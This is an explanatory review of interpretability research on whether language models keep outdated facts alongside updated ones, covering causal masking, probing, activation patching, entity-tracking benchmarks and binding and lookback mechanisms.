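# Whether Outdated Facts Persist Alongside Updated Ones in Language Model Representations

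## What does it mean for an outdated fact to persist in a language model?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one small piece at a time. Many texts describe things that change. For example, a customer books a table for four and then makes it six, a program assigns a variable twice, or an assistant with access to someone's files moves a document and has to find it again an hour later. Each text gives two answers to the same question, and only the later one is right. Researchers can record the numbers a model computes while it processes such a text and check what happens inside the model to the outdated answer.

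In the text "The key is in the drawer. Anna moved the key to the safe. The key is in the", the correct next word is "safe". The first sentence states a superseded fact, one that a newer fact has replaced. "Drawer" is the old value and "safe" is the current value. Continuing with "drawer" is an old-value error, but even a model that correctly continues with "safe" may still carry "drawer" somewhere inside it. Whether it does depends a good deal on what "carry" means, and the possible meanings only make sense with a rough picture of how the model works.

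### Inside a transformer

Almost all of today's language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of several dozen layers. The vector that the model holds for one token after one layer is a hidden state. Each layer adds its output to the vector and passes on the sum, and this running sum at one token position is the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step from one layer to the next as

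new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

Nothing in this sum deletes anything. To get rid of a piece of information, a layer would have to add its negative.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. Attention moves information between positions. Every layer has many attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes three vectors from the hidden state at every token: a query, a key and a value. (These value vectors have nothing to do with the old and current values of a fact. The overlap is an accident of terminology.) The weight that position t gives to position s is

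weight(t, s) = softmax over s of (query at t · key at s) / √d

where d is the length of the key vectors and softmax turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The head then takes the weighted average of the value vectors, and after one more linear step the result goes into the residual stream at t.

Models that generate text are decoders, in which a causal mask restricts each token to drawing on itself and earlier tokens. The mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. Earlier tokens never need to be recomputed, so the software keeps their keys and values in memory and adds one entry for each new token. *InfoFlow KV* (2026) and most of the literature call this memory the key–value cache.

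In the example, "drawer" and "safe" are at mention positions, the tokens where the text states a value. The final "the" is the answer position, the last token before the model produces its answer. At the answer position, the model can still attend to everything it computed at "drawer".

### Four things "persist" can mean

- The old value is readable at its mention position. A simple classifier can recover "drawer" from the hidden states at the place where the text mentioned the drawer.
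- The old value is readable at the answer position. The hidden state at the final "the" still identifies the drawer as the key's earlier place, even as the model is about to produce "safe".
- The old value is causally active. Changing or blocking the information about the drawer changes the model's output.
- The old value is recoverable from the weights. Here the old fact never appears in the prompt. The model learned in training who runs a certain company, and someone later changed its weights so that it names the successor. The old name persists if there is still a way to get it out of the changed model.

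None of these implies the next. A value can be present at the answer position without any later layer using it. It can also affect the output without being readable at the answer position, if the classifier is too simple or is applied to the wrong layer.

In a standard decoder, a value that is readable at the mention position stays readable there after a later update, because the causal mask prevents later tokens from changing earlier hidden states. An experiment therefore only has to show that the value was readable there in the first place. Before the first layer, the vector at each position depends only on the token and its position, so adding Anna's sentence later doesn't change the vectors at "drawer" or at any token before it. If the hidden states at these positions are unchanged up to some layer, they are also unchanged at the next, because attention there draws only on these positions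 and the MLP draws only on the position itself. By induction, they are unchanged at every layer, and so are the keys and values computed from them. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) gives this proof and lists its requirements: causal masking, position encodings that depend only on the index, and deterministic decoding.

So the model's record of "drawer" at the mention position is numerically identical to what it was before Anna touched the key, and a classifier that could read it then can still read it with the same accuracy. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) reports that both old and new values are readable at their mentions in eight models, and notes that this persistence does not by itself establish any mechanism for updating. In this sense, every standard decoder retains the superseded fact, so retention is not evidence of how well a particular model copes with change.

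This guarantee holds only while the text stays in the context and the software does not change the cache. It does not hold for recurrent models, which can revise a stored state as they process more text. It also covers only tokens that come before the update. Because "safe" comes after "drawer", the hidden state at "safe" may contain information about both places.

The mask also doesn't determine how later tokens use the old record. The key vectors at "drawer" stay fixed, but the queries compared with them depend on the later tokens. Training could produce queries that skip a location once a later sentence has changed it, or heads that retrieve both locations, with later layers selecting between them. The architecture doesn't determine which happens, so the other three kinds of persistence are empirical questions.

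### Reading a hidden state

The standard tool for finding out what a hidden state contains is a probe, a small classifier with the hidden state h as its input. The usual form is linear:

p = softmax(Wh + b)

W is a matrix with one row for each candidate answer (drawer, safe, shelf and so on), and b is a list of offsets. Wh + b gives each candidate a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. To test for the old value at the answer position, researchers run a model on many texts about keys and containers, collect the hidden state h at the final "the" in some layer, and label each hidden state with the key's earlier location. They fit W and b on some of the texts and test on the rest, without changing the language model's weights.

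A probe can achieve high accuracy because the hidden states contain the information in an accessible form, or because the probe is powerful enough to learn the task by itself. To distinguish these cases, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, created a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's label. They trained the same kind of probe on the control task and a real one, and called the difference in accuracy the probe's selectivity. On part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe scored 97.2% against 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the control, so it mainly added capacity to memorise,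 which is a good reason to prefer linear probes.

Many later studies use an easier control and shuffle the labels across examples. *When Context Changes* (2026) does this for probes at the answer position, and *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles the labels of whole sequences at once. This check is weaker than it looks, because a probe trained on shuffled labels has nothing real to learn and will score near chance on held-out texts almost regardless of what the hidden states contain. Beating that score rules out uneven label frequencies and leaks between the training and test texts as explanations, but it does not show whether the probe found the key's earlier location or only detected the word "drawer". "Readable" should therefore mean that a probe recovers the information on held-out examples better than controls do, and the choice of controls matters as much as the accuracy.

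### Changing the computation

A probe shows only what a separate classifier can extract from a model's vector, so researchers have to alter the model's computation and measure the output to learn how the model itself uses that vector.

The measurement needs some care, because the model's answer is a blunt instrument. Suppose the model gives "safe" a probability of 0.97 and "drawer" 0.01, and after some intervention "drawer" falls to 0.0001. The answer is "safe" both times, yet "drawer" has become a hundred times less likely. Studies therefore track the log-probability margin between the two values:

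m = log P(drawer) − log P(safe)

In this invented case, m falls from about −4.6 to about −9.2. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends measures of this kind because most effects of interventions add up in the model's raw scores, whereas probabilities exaggerate changes near a threshold and hide them elsewhere.

The bluntest intervention is attention blocking, which sets the attention weight from later tokens to the word "drawer" to zero. Blocking attention only from the answer position is not enough, because tokens in between may already have picked up the information and can pass it on. Dokme and Heck therefore block it from every later position, in every layer and head, and compare the result with blocking an equally long stretch of text elsewhere. If m drops when "drawer" is blocked but does not change when the other text is blocked, the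 mention of the drawer was contributing to the output.

As Dokme and Heck point out, masking the only occurrence of "drawer" will tend to lower the model's support for "drawer" whether or not the key is still there, because the model has nothing left to copy. A drop alone is therefore weak evidence of anything specific to superseded facts. So they compare the size of the drop between twin dialogues, which have the same two values at the same positions and differ only in a closing cue that makes the earlier value current in one twin and superseded in the other.

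Activation patching is more precise. It takes two texts that differ in one respect, say "drawer" against "shelf", and runs the model on both. A third run then processes one text (the recipient) with a hidden state copied in from the other (the donor), at one chosen layer and position. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, express the effect as a recovered fraction:

R = (patched output − recipient output) / (donor output − recipient output)

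The output can be the margin m or any other number the model produces. If R is 0, the patch did not change the output, and if R is 1, the model behaves as if it had received the donor text. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish restoring a behaviour in a run that lacked it, which shows that the patched states are sufficient for the behaviour, from breaking it in a run that had it, which shows that they are necessary.

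Position also matters, because replacing the hidden state at "drawer" in an early layer is close to editing the prompt. A positive result then shows that the words the model was given have a causal effect on its answer, but it does not reveal a stored belief about the key's former place. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) describes transplants meant to change where a model located certain objects after a series of swaps. The first version changed the object's location in all 144 cases. But when asked what the last swap had said, the model also gave the transplanted version in all 48 cases. The patch had replaced the text, so the researchers dropped the design.

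A third method uses the probe itself as a scalpel. If w is the direction in which a probe finds the old value, then

h′ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

is the same hidden state with that direction removed. A change in the output after this step suggests that the model was using what the probe had found. No change is much harder to interpret, because, as Barez and colleagues note, the same information may survive in redundant form or reach the output by another route. The full title of *Refit the Probe* puts it flatly: single-direction ablation is not a necessity test. Positive results can mislead as well. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching a narrow subspace can shift the output by waking a pathway that is normally dormant, which makes the subspace look like the place where the model keeps the information when it is not.

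When the old value is stored in the weights, researchers need a different comparison because there is no mention in the prompt to block or swap. They can rephrase the question until the old answer comes out, or probe the changed model's hidden states for it. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) uses a probe that cannot learn the deleted information from its own training data. The network is first trained further on sequences that no longer use certain rules. The probe is then trained only on sequences built with the surviving rules and tested on sequences that contain a deleted one. It can score well only if the network still represents the deleted rules, and in the same way as the rules that stayed in use. A low score is ambiguous, because the information may have changed form without disappearing.

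### How a probe can find an old value that is not there

Most of the difficulty is in interpreting high probe scores at the answer position, which are easy to get. The simplest problem is that the old word is still in the prompt. If "drawer" occurs in the text, the key was probably in the drawer at some point, so a probe can score well just by detecting which words have occurred. A classifier that sees only word counts and has no access to the model is therefore an essential baseline. Mouseli and Moayedi ran one in a task where a model has to keep track of which files are locked. It did about as well as their probes, with a balanced accuracy of 0.77 against 0.79 for the probe on one of their models.

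Old and new states also overlap. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use stories about seven boxes and a hundred possible objects, and train one yes-or-no probe per object to predict whether the box in question contains it. In their sample story, Box 1 holds a peach and a watch, and then an apple is moved in. Of the 100 objects, 99 have the same label before and after the move, so a probe that reads only the current contents will seem excellent at predicting the earlier contents. Tang and colleagues also score only the objects that the story mentions, but this only partly helps, because eight of the nine mentioned objects still have the same label before and after.

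A related problem arises when the old value can be inferred from the current one. A lock that has changed once and is now open must have been closed. A probe that reads the current state perfectly can therefore also predict the old state perfectly if its labels are flipped, even if the old state isn't stored in the vector. This effect is smaller when there are more alternatives. If a key has moved once among K equally likely places, knowing where it is now raises the chance of guessing where it was from 1/K to 1/(K − 1). The chance rises from 10% to about 11% with ten places, and from 50% to 100% with two.

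A signal that is really present in a model may still have no effect on its output. Barez and colleagues describe "leftover" information from earlier processing that later layers never use. *When Context Changes* reports that when a model wrongly gives the old value, a probe can usually still read the current one from the final layer. An outdated value could likewise be readable without affecting the answer.

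The matched designs described above deal with some of this. Dokme and Heck's twins hold the words almost constant, and Mouseli and Moayedi use pairs of histories that differ in a single opening value. But in the twins the current value changes along with the status of the old one, and once a lock in Mouseli and Moayedi's pairs has toggled, the current values differ as well. Those designs suit the questions their authors asked. Isolating an old value at the answer position takes texts that vary the old value and hold the current one fixed, for example:

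"The key is in the drawer and the coin is in the shoebox. Anna moved both to the safe. The key is in the"

"The key is in the shoebox and the coin is in the drawer. Anna moved both to the safe. The key is in the"

The two texts contain the same words equally often and describe the same current state. They differ only in the old binding, the link between an entity and its attribute, here between the key and its former place. Half the texts should mention the coin first, so that word order doesn't reveal which container held the key. Neither a word-count classifier nor a perfect reading of where things are now can then identify that container better than chance. If a linear probe at the final "the" scores above 50% on held-out texts, but only 50% with shuffled labels, the old value is readable at that token.

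Comparing the model's outputs on the two texts is already part of the causal test. "Safe" is the right answer to both, so any consistent difference between them in log P(drawer) − log P(shoebox) means that the key's former place is affecting the output. To find the route, we copy the hidden state at the final "the" from one text into the other, one layer at a time, and compute R for that difference. If R is already close to 1 in a middle layer, the old value has reached the answer position by that layer. If R stays near 0 until the late layers, those layers are still reading the old value from the place where the text first mentioned it.

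## Can language models follow a world that changes as a text proceeds?

Asking what happens to old values makes sense only if models can get to the current ones, and for some years it was unclear that they could. The ability is called entity tracking: keeping account of where things are and what they are like as a text describes changes. Toshniwal (2022), in *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking*, writes the task as a function:

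f(entity, attribute, sentences so far) = value

For the key's location, f gives "drawer" after the first sentence and "safe" after the second. Early tests included bAbI, which has questions about the locations and relations of entities, and ProPara, which tests whether a model can track what exists and where in descriptions of scientific processes. Toshniwal also recounts a prompt that Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020. In it, the narrator has left some clothes at the dry cleaner's, hasn't collected them yet, and asks where they are. GPT-3's continuation, "I have a lot of clothes," didn't give their location.

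### Beakers and text adventures

An evasive answer doesn't show whether the model lacks the information or fails to express it. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) therefore looked for the information in the hidden states of T5 and BART. Both models have an encoder without a causal mask, so a later sentence can change the hidden states at an earlier mention, which can't happen in a standard decoder.

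Li and colleagues' first dataset, Alchemy, describes the contents of seven beakers and then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. They trained the models to predict the next instruction, froze the encoder, and fitted a linear probe to the average hidden state over a beaker's initial description. The probe predicted the colour and amount of liquid in that beaker after the latest instruction. The second dataset, TextWorld, consists of text adventures in which a player opens chests and picks up keys. For this dataset, the probe classified statements about the objects as true, false or unknown.

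| Percentage correct | Alchemy, each beaker | Alchemy, all beakers at once | TextWorld, each entity or pair | TextWorld, whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Probe on BART | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| Assuming nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |

T5's low whole-state score on Alchemy is about what its beaker score implies. If errors on the seven beakers were independent, all seven would be right 0.755⁷ ≈ 14% of the time. The best place to read a beaker's final contents was the colour word in its initial description, where the text mentions the old value.

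Li and colleagues then took two texts with the same initial description, one that drained beaker one and one that drained beaker two. In the encoding of the first text, they replaced the hidden states for the description of beaker two with those from the second text. If those states represented beaker two's current contents, the model should continue as though both beakers were empty. With T5, 75.4% of the continuations were consistent with two empty beakers, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the unmixed encodings.

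*Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) showed that this result was only weak evidence that the models kept an up-to-date picture of the world. In 62.7% of the probed cases, the beaker's contents were the same as at the start. In another 24.9%, the beaker had held liquid and was now empty, which an instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker" reveals regardless of what the beaker held before. The probe scored 86.8% on these two easy groups together, but only 3.1% on the remaining 12.4% of cases, which require combining the initial contents with the later changes. The probe could have achieved most of its success by reading the initial colour at the colour word.

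The intervention has a similar flaw. The copied hidden states always came from a text that drained the beaker completely, so the experiment mainly shows that the word "drain" affected those states. To show that they represent the beaker's actual contents, the researchers would have needed an operation whose result depends on what the beaker held before.

### The boxes benchmark

Kim and Schuster built a replacement that removes these shortcuts. It consists of the seven-box stories that Tang and colleagues later probed. Each story lists the boxes' initial contents and then applies three kinds of operation: putting an object into a box, removing one, or moving one between boxes. No operation empties a box regardless of its contents, so no single phrase reveals the answer.

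In one item, Box 6 starts with a glass and a knife. The glass then moves to Box 4, a gift goes into Box 5, a guitar moves from Box 2 to Box 6, milk goes into Box 4, and a mirror and a sheet leave Box 3. The model should then say that Box 6 contains the guitar and the knife.

Repeating the initial contents gives the wrong answer here, but it would give the right one for Box 1, which no operation has affected. Each operation affects at most two of the seven boxes, so unaffected boxes are common. Kim and Schuster therefore report accuracy by the number of operations that affected the box. They also compare the models with a baseline that randomly selects up to three objects from the clauses mentioning the box.

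GPT-3 and Flan-T5, a version of T5 tuned to follow instructions, mostly repeated each box's initial contents. Flan-T5's accuracy was consistently high when a box's contents matched its initial ones and close to zero when they didn't. GPT-3.5 was the only one of the main models compared that consistently beat the baseline on changed boxes, and it still got more than a quarter of them right after seven operations. GPT-4 did considerably better, though its accuracy also fell as the operations accumulated. Small models could learn the task too. After training on stories about boxes, T5 was nearly perfect on new stories of the same form.

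### Does training on code help?

The GPT-3.5 models had trained on large amounts of program code, and Kim and Schuster suspected that this made the difference. Their explanation is plausible because writing code requires keeping track of each variable's current value. But OpenAI had disclosed little about how its models differed, so the comparison couldn't show whether code training was responsible.

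*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) compares how well open models track entities before and after additional training on code. The training clearly helped Llama 2 at 13 and 70 billion parameters, and DeepSeek at 7 billion. The gains were minor for Llama 2 at 7 billion and Gemma at 8 billion. With or without the extra training, neither of those two models beat the random baseline once more than a couple of operations had affected the box.

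Additional training on mathematics gave no consistent benefit, but this is only weak evidence that it doesn't help, because some of the mathematical datasets were far smaller than the code ones. Alignment tuning, which makes models more useful in conversation, helped the base models but had mixed effects on the code-trained ones. The best model overall, an instruction-tuned Code Llama with 70 billion parameters, scored 64.9% on boxes that at least one operation had affected.

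In the same experiments, the original Llama 7B scored 28.7% overall, but this average overstates its ability to track changes. It was right on 97.9% of the untouched boxes and 4.3% of the others.

### Stories and conversations

Text about seven numbered boxes is unusual, and a model might follow ordinary stories better. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) wrote short narratives about people tidying their rooms, with up to four objects to track. They asked models directly where an object was, and also compared the probabilities a model gave to two continuations, only one of which had the object picked up from the right place. They gave 48 people the same kinds of tasks, with 40 seconds to read a story and 15 to respond.

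People chose the right continuation 79.3% of the time. Accuracy in the Pythia family of open models rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters (chance is 50%) to 89.6% at 12 billion, and reached the human level at 410 million. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, both from 2024, were nearly perfect at every level of difficulty. Replacing the objects with made-up words or absurd choices such as a volcano changed accuracy by no more than three percentage points, so the models weren't relying only on where keys and wallets are usually put.

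The comparison with humans calls for caution because the people worked under time pressure, while a transformer can attend to every earlier word. Kim and Schuster had argued that a fair comparison would let people reread the text. The result is consistent with the code hypothesis, since Pythia's training data includes code. But it shows that the model sizes required in earlier work were partly due to the boxes format.

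Results also depend on the test format. In the OLMo 2 family, instruction tuning raised accuracy on the direct questions by up to 52 points but didn't improve the choice between continuations. At one billion parameters, it lowered that score from 88.5% to 78.0%. A model can therefore answer a direct question wrongly even when it assigns a higher probability to the right place.

Conversations are harder, because speakers imply things and leave things out. In *PRAGWORLD*, Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues made seven kinds of small change to conversations between two people, such as changing "he didn't" to "he did" in a reply about whether Noah left oranges in the garage. On the hand-made conversations, the best models answered about three quarters of the individual questions correctly, but they answered correctly for both the original and every altered version of a conversation 49% of the time.

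These alterations replace the original words, so the altered text contains no outdated fact. The scores measure whether a model detects a small difference between two texts, which is necessary for following an update but isn't the same as following one. In a second test that comes closer to measuring this, Vashistha and colleagues cut 15 conversations off at successive points and asked yes-or-no questions about the people and things mentioned so far. GPT-3.5 answered 86% correctly and Llama 3.1 8B 85%. None of the models in this study is recent, so the results don't show how well today's best systems would do.

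### Tracking by combining changes

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied how a transformer could compute a current state by reducing the problem to permutations. A model reads a sequence of shuffles of three or five objects and has to give the resulting order after each one. Many other tracking tasks can be translated into the five-object version.

The obvious method is to apply the shuffles one at a time. The researchers found no evidence that any of their models did this. Some models instead behaved as though they used an associative algorithm, which relies on the fact that shuffles can be grouped: doing A, B, C and D in turn is the same as doing "A then B" followed by "C then D". If h(t, l) is the combined shuffle held at position t after layer l, then

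h(t, l) = h(t − 2^(l−1), l − 1) followed by h(t, l − 1)

With eight shuffles, the last position holds shuffles 7 and 8 combined after one layer, and shuffles 5 to 8 after two. The third layer combines this with the result for shuffles 1 to 4, held at position 4, to get the final order. Each layer doubles the number of shuffles covered, so seven layers are enough for a hundred shuffles.

The third step is the most relevant to outdated facts. Combining shuffles 1 to 4 gives the arrangement after the fourth shuffle, which is four changes out of date by the end. The algorithm therefore uses an outdated state to compute the current one.

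Other models used what the researchers call a parity-associative algorithm. Any shuffle can be built from swaps of two objects, and its parity is whether the number of swaps is odd or even. Parities can be added in any order, so early layers can compute the total in parallel. This rules out half of the possible arrangements, and a computation like the associative one narrows down the rest.

The evidence comes from patching and probes. The researchers took pairs of sequences that differed only in the first shuffle and copied a stretch of hidden states, starting at the beginning, from one into the other. In the associative models, the length of the stretch they had to copy to change the answer grew exponentially with the layer, as expected from the doubling. In the parity models, a linear probe could read the parity from early layers. The associative models generally did better on sequences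 longer than those in training.

Li and colleagues note that such signatures are necessary for each algorithm but don't prove that a model uses it. They also leave open whether the same mechanisms apply to natural language, and a finding by Tang and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that they do. In that study, models on the boxes task gathered the relevant information when the question arrived, and Tang and colleagues suspect this is because the text names the objects that move.

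### What right and wrong answers leave open

As with the key in the safe, a correct answer about Box 6 doesn't show that its old contents have stopped affecting the model's probabilities. The model can also answer correctly by using a rule that fails in other cases. When Tang and colleagues removed an object from one box and later put it into another, CodeLlama-13B wrongly left the object out of its answer in 62% of cases, as though the earlier removal still applied, compared with 1% for Llama-3.1-70B. The original benchmark can't detect this failure because it never brings a removed object back.

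Researchers can learn more from wrong answers, but only if they sort them. For Box 6, "the glass and the knife" repeats the initial contents. "The knife" is also outdated, since it was correct after the glass was removed and before the guitar was added. "The glass, the guitar and the knife" was never correct and mixes old contents with new, while "the milk and the knife" includes an object from a different box. The benchmark's accuracy measure treats all four as equal errors.

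Drożdż and Heilbron acknowledge that they compared how often people and models fail, but not the types of error they make. Their test items would make that second comparison difficult. In one story, Emma moves a wallet from a bag to a box, and the wrong continuation has her pick it up from the bag. In another, Mia moves a key from a drawer to a bag, and the wrong continuation has her take it from a box, where it has never been. A failure on the wallet story could mean that the old location prevailed over the new one, but a failure on the key story couldn't, and the reported accuracy combines both kinds of item.

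## Does a model overwrite the old state or work out the change when asked?

Accuracy scores can't show how a model gets from "drawer" to "safe". The model could work out the new state as soon as it reads about a change and store the result, or it could store each sentence roughly as it comes and combine them only when asked a question. Similarly, a shop can update its stock count after every sale or add up the receipts when someone asks.

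The causal mask prevents a model from changing its representations of earlier tokens. To "overwrite" the old state, the model would instead use a later token, such as the full stop after Anna's sentence, to store a new record of where everything is, and then answer from that record. "Drawer" would stay in the cache but wouldn't affect the answer. If the model instead works out the change when asked, it goes back to the original sentences every time, and some mechanism has to stop it from answering with the old value.

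### Binding identifiers

Either way, the model has to represent which value belongs to which entity. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied texts in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To name Bob's city, a model needs to represent that Bob goes with Thailand, and not just that the text mentions both. They propose that the model gives each pair a shared label, a binding identifier, and adds it to the hidden states of both members:

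hidden state at the k-th name = f(name) + b(k)

hidden state at the k-th country = g(country) + c(k)

The vectors b(k) and c(k) both represent the identifier k. To find where Bob lives, the model retrieves the country whose identifier matches Bob's.

If this is right, swapping the identifiers without changing the names or countries should swap the answers. Feng and Steinhardt estimated c(1) − c(0) by averaging over many texts, added it to the hidden state of the first country and subtracted it from that of the second. LLaMA 30B's accuracy on the two people fell from 99% and 100% to 0% and 3%. Swapping the identifiers on the names instead reduced accuracy to 0% and 1%. Swapping both makes the identifiers match again, and accuracy rose back to 97% and 99%. Random vectors had almost no effect.

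This evidence suggests that a binding is a match between two labels. A model could therefore handle a change by looking for a different label, without changing the hidden states that carry the original facts.

The identifiers seem to encode mainly the order of mention, which becomes less reliable in longer texts. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested this with lists of 20 groups of entities. In Gemma 2 2B, order of mention determined the answer near the start and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle, where the signal spread over neighbouring items. Models from three families made up for this by looking for the question's word and retrieving whatever the text pairs with it, or by following a pointer directly to the answer word. A combination of all three methods predicted the models' next-token probabilities with 95%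 agreement.

### Lookbacks

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the identifiers from the text to the answer. In their stories, two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains.

They call the mechanism they found a lookback. The model makes two copies of one identifier. One copy, the address, sits beside information that may be needed later. The other, the pointer, goes to the token that needs the information. The pointer shapes that token's query vector and the address shapes the earlier token's key vector, so attention connects the two and brings the information forward. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the process runs as follows:

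1. In layers 20 to 34, the tokens for the characters and containers carry identifiers such as "second character" and "second container".
2. In layers 33 to 38, the token "coffee" carries the identifiers of Carla and the cup as its address, together with an identifier of its own, "second drink".
3. By layer 34, attention has copied the identifiers of Carla and the cup from the question to the answer position. They match the address at "coffee" and bring back "second drink", which the answer position holds in layers 34 to 52.
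4. Between layers 52 and 56, "second drink" acts as a pointer itself, and the model fetches the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues paired the story with another in which Carla and her cup come first and the drinks are new, so the right answer is "tea", the first drink mentioned. They then copied the hidden state at the answer position from this second story into the original. Copying it after layer 56 made the model answer "tea" in all 80 cases. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer", which is the first drink in the original story but the wrong answer in both. In those layers, the answer position holds a reference to a place in the text, and it holds the word itself only in later layers.

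Probes could therefore miss old values. For example, a probe trained to recognise the names of drinks could find none in layer 45, even though the model retrieves one a few layers later.

Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B showed the same pattern. The stories are very small, though. With three characters instead of two, none of the three models could reliably take account of who had seen what.

### When the old value is the right answer

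Suppose Ben put the key in the drawer and left the room before Anna moved it to the safe. The right answer to "Where is the key?" is now the safe, but the right answer to "Where will Ben look for the key?" is still the drawer, the old value. Psychologists use stories like this, such as the Sally–Anne test, to examine whether people can follow someone else's mistaken belief. A model that kept only the latest state would fail such a test because it would no longer have the old location.

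Keeping the old value is not a defect in itself. Prakash and colleagues point out that a model processes a text before it receives the questions that follow. It therefore makes sense to store information with an address and select later what to retrieve.

Their own stories only partly test this, because each character fills a different container and nobody replaces anything. The stories differ in who can see whom. When the text states that Bob can observe Carla, the model forms another identifier in that sentence, in layers 10 to 23. Between layers 24 and 31, the question's tokens attend back to that identifier, which gives the model access to what Carla did when it answers a question about Bob's beliefs. If Bob can't see Carla, the right answer about her cup is "unknown".

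BigToM, an existing benchmark of stories about true and false beliefs, comes closer to a real update. One story's candidate answers are oat milk, mentioned first, and almond milk, mentioned later. Prakash and colleagues copied the hidden state at the answer position from an unrelated story, where the first-mentioned state was the right answer, into the milk story. Between layers 33 and 51, this switched the answer from almond milk to oat milk. The earlier value was still available, and the pointer determined which of the two the model retrieved. The researchers call the BigToM evidence preliminary, partly because the stories are too irregular for all the experiments. The pointer also lay along different directions in the hidden states than in their own stories.

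### Does a model carry a user's belief along?

In a conversation, a model has to infer what the user believes, and it may need that information many messages later. Kamdar (2025), in *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?*, tested whether Qwen3-8B carries that information forward or looks it up. The conversations started from 121 facts that people often get wrong, such as whether the Great Wall is visible from space. GPT-5-mini played a user who believed the claim, disbelieved it or was unsure. The user then talked about something else for three to six turns before asking a neutral question about the original subject.

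A linear probe at the last token of that question recovered the user's belief with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 57.9% for a classifier given only the words. A second probe predicted with 78.3% accuracy whether the claim was true, which Kamdar calls the world state.

Kamdar then blocked attention from that last token to the user's first message, in every layer and head, and retrained both probes. Accuracy on the user's belief fell to between 38% and 40%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing among three options. Accuracy on the world state stayed above 80%. The last token could still attend to all the messages in between, so the model apparently hadn't been keeping a running copy of the belief there, at least in a form that a linear probe could read.

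The contrast between the two probes is less informative than it looks. A model can learn in training whether the Great Wall is visible from space, and the final question raises the subject again, so the world-state probe's result may not have depended on the first message. The users also never change their minds, so nothing in these conversations becomes outdated. Kamdar tried to change the model's replies by adding a belief direction to its hidden states and by patching, but neither method worked reliably, and it remains unclear whether the model uses the belief that the probe reads.

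### When the contents of a box become readable

In the boxes benchmark, unlike most of these texts, the world changes halfway through. If a model keeps a full record of that world and updates it while reading, its hidden state at the end of the story should encode where every object is. Tang and colleagues tested this in CodeLlama-13B with 100 global probes, one per object, that predict which of the seven boxes, if any, holds that object. They compared these with their local probes, the yes-or-no probes for the box in the question. Both kinds use the hidden state at the final "the" in "Box 1 contains the".

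For objects mentioned in a story, the global probes scored below 0.3 (chance was about 0.12), and the local probes scored close to 0.9 (chance was about 0.5). Other probes easily identified which objects the story had mentioned at all. The model therefore represents which objects have been mentioned at that point, but it does not seem to represent which box each one is in. Results for Llama-3.1-70B were similar.

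The gap between 0.3 and 0.9 somewhat exaggerates the difference. Choosing among eight answers is harder than answering yes or no, and for most boxes the answer is nearly always no. In the sample story, Box 3 holds only the television, so a probe that always answered "no" would be correct for eight of the nine objects mentioned, or 89%.

A fairer comparison uses the same yes-or-no task at different points in the text. Tang and colleagues trained probes at the box number in each sentence that describes a change, to predict what that box contained at that moment. Their accuracy was 88%, close to the 89% at the final "the". But the probes detected only 29% of the objects that were really in the box, and only 13% of their positive answers were correct. At the final "the", those figures were 63% and 57%. The contents of a box are therefore much easier to read after the question appears, though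 the probes still make many errors.

The model could still work through the changes in order, one layer at a time, after the question appears. In that case, the box's earlier contents should be most readable in the earlier layers and its current contents in the later ones. Tang and colleagues trained separate probes for each earlier state and found that all the states were most readable in about the same layers, with lower scores for the earlier states. They conclude that the model combines the relevant sentences in parallel.

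Because the old and new labels overlap, the scores for earlier states are not evidence that the old contents are still readable at the answer position. The overlap also weakens the conclusion about order. Only the objects that moved could reveal an early peak for the old state, but the reported averages cover every object the story mentions. A test restricted to the moved objects would be more convincing.

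The parallel account also doesn't hold for every transformer, because the models Li and colleagues trained on shuffles build up the combined result across layers.

### The remove tag

If a model goes back to the original sentences, adding an object to a box is easy, because "Put the watch into Box 1" can work much like "The peach is in Box 1". Tang and colleagues found that largely different attention heads link the object to the box in the two kinds of sentence. But in both cases the model passes on the object's position through the same directions in the residual stream, so later heads can fetch the watch in the same way as the peach.

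Removing an object is harder, because the sentence that put it there is still in the cache. An instruction such as "Remove the apple from Box 0" also mentions the apple again. Tang and colleagues compared stories with and without such an instruction and measured the raw score that CodeLlama-13B gave each object as the next word. Adding the instruction raised most objects' scores, probably because it makes the task clearer, but the removed object's score stayed about the same on average.

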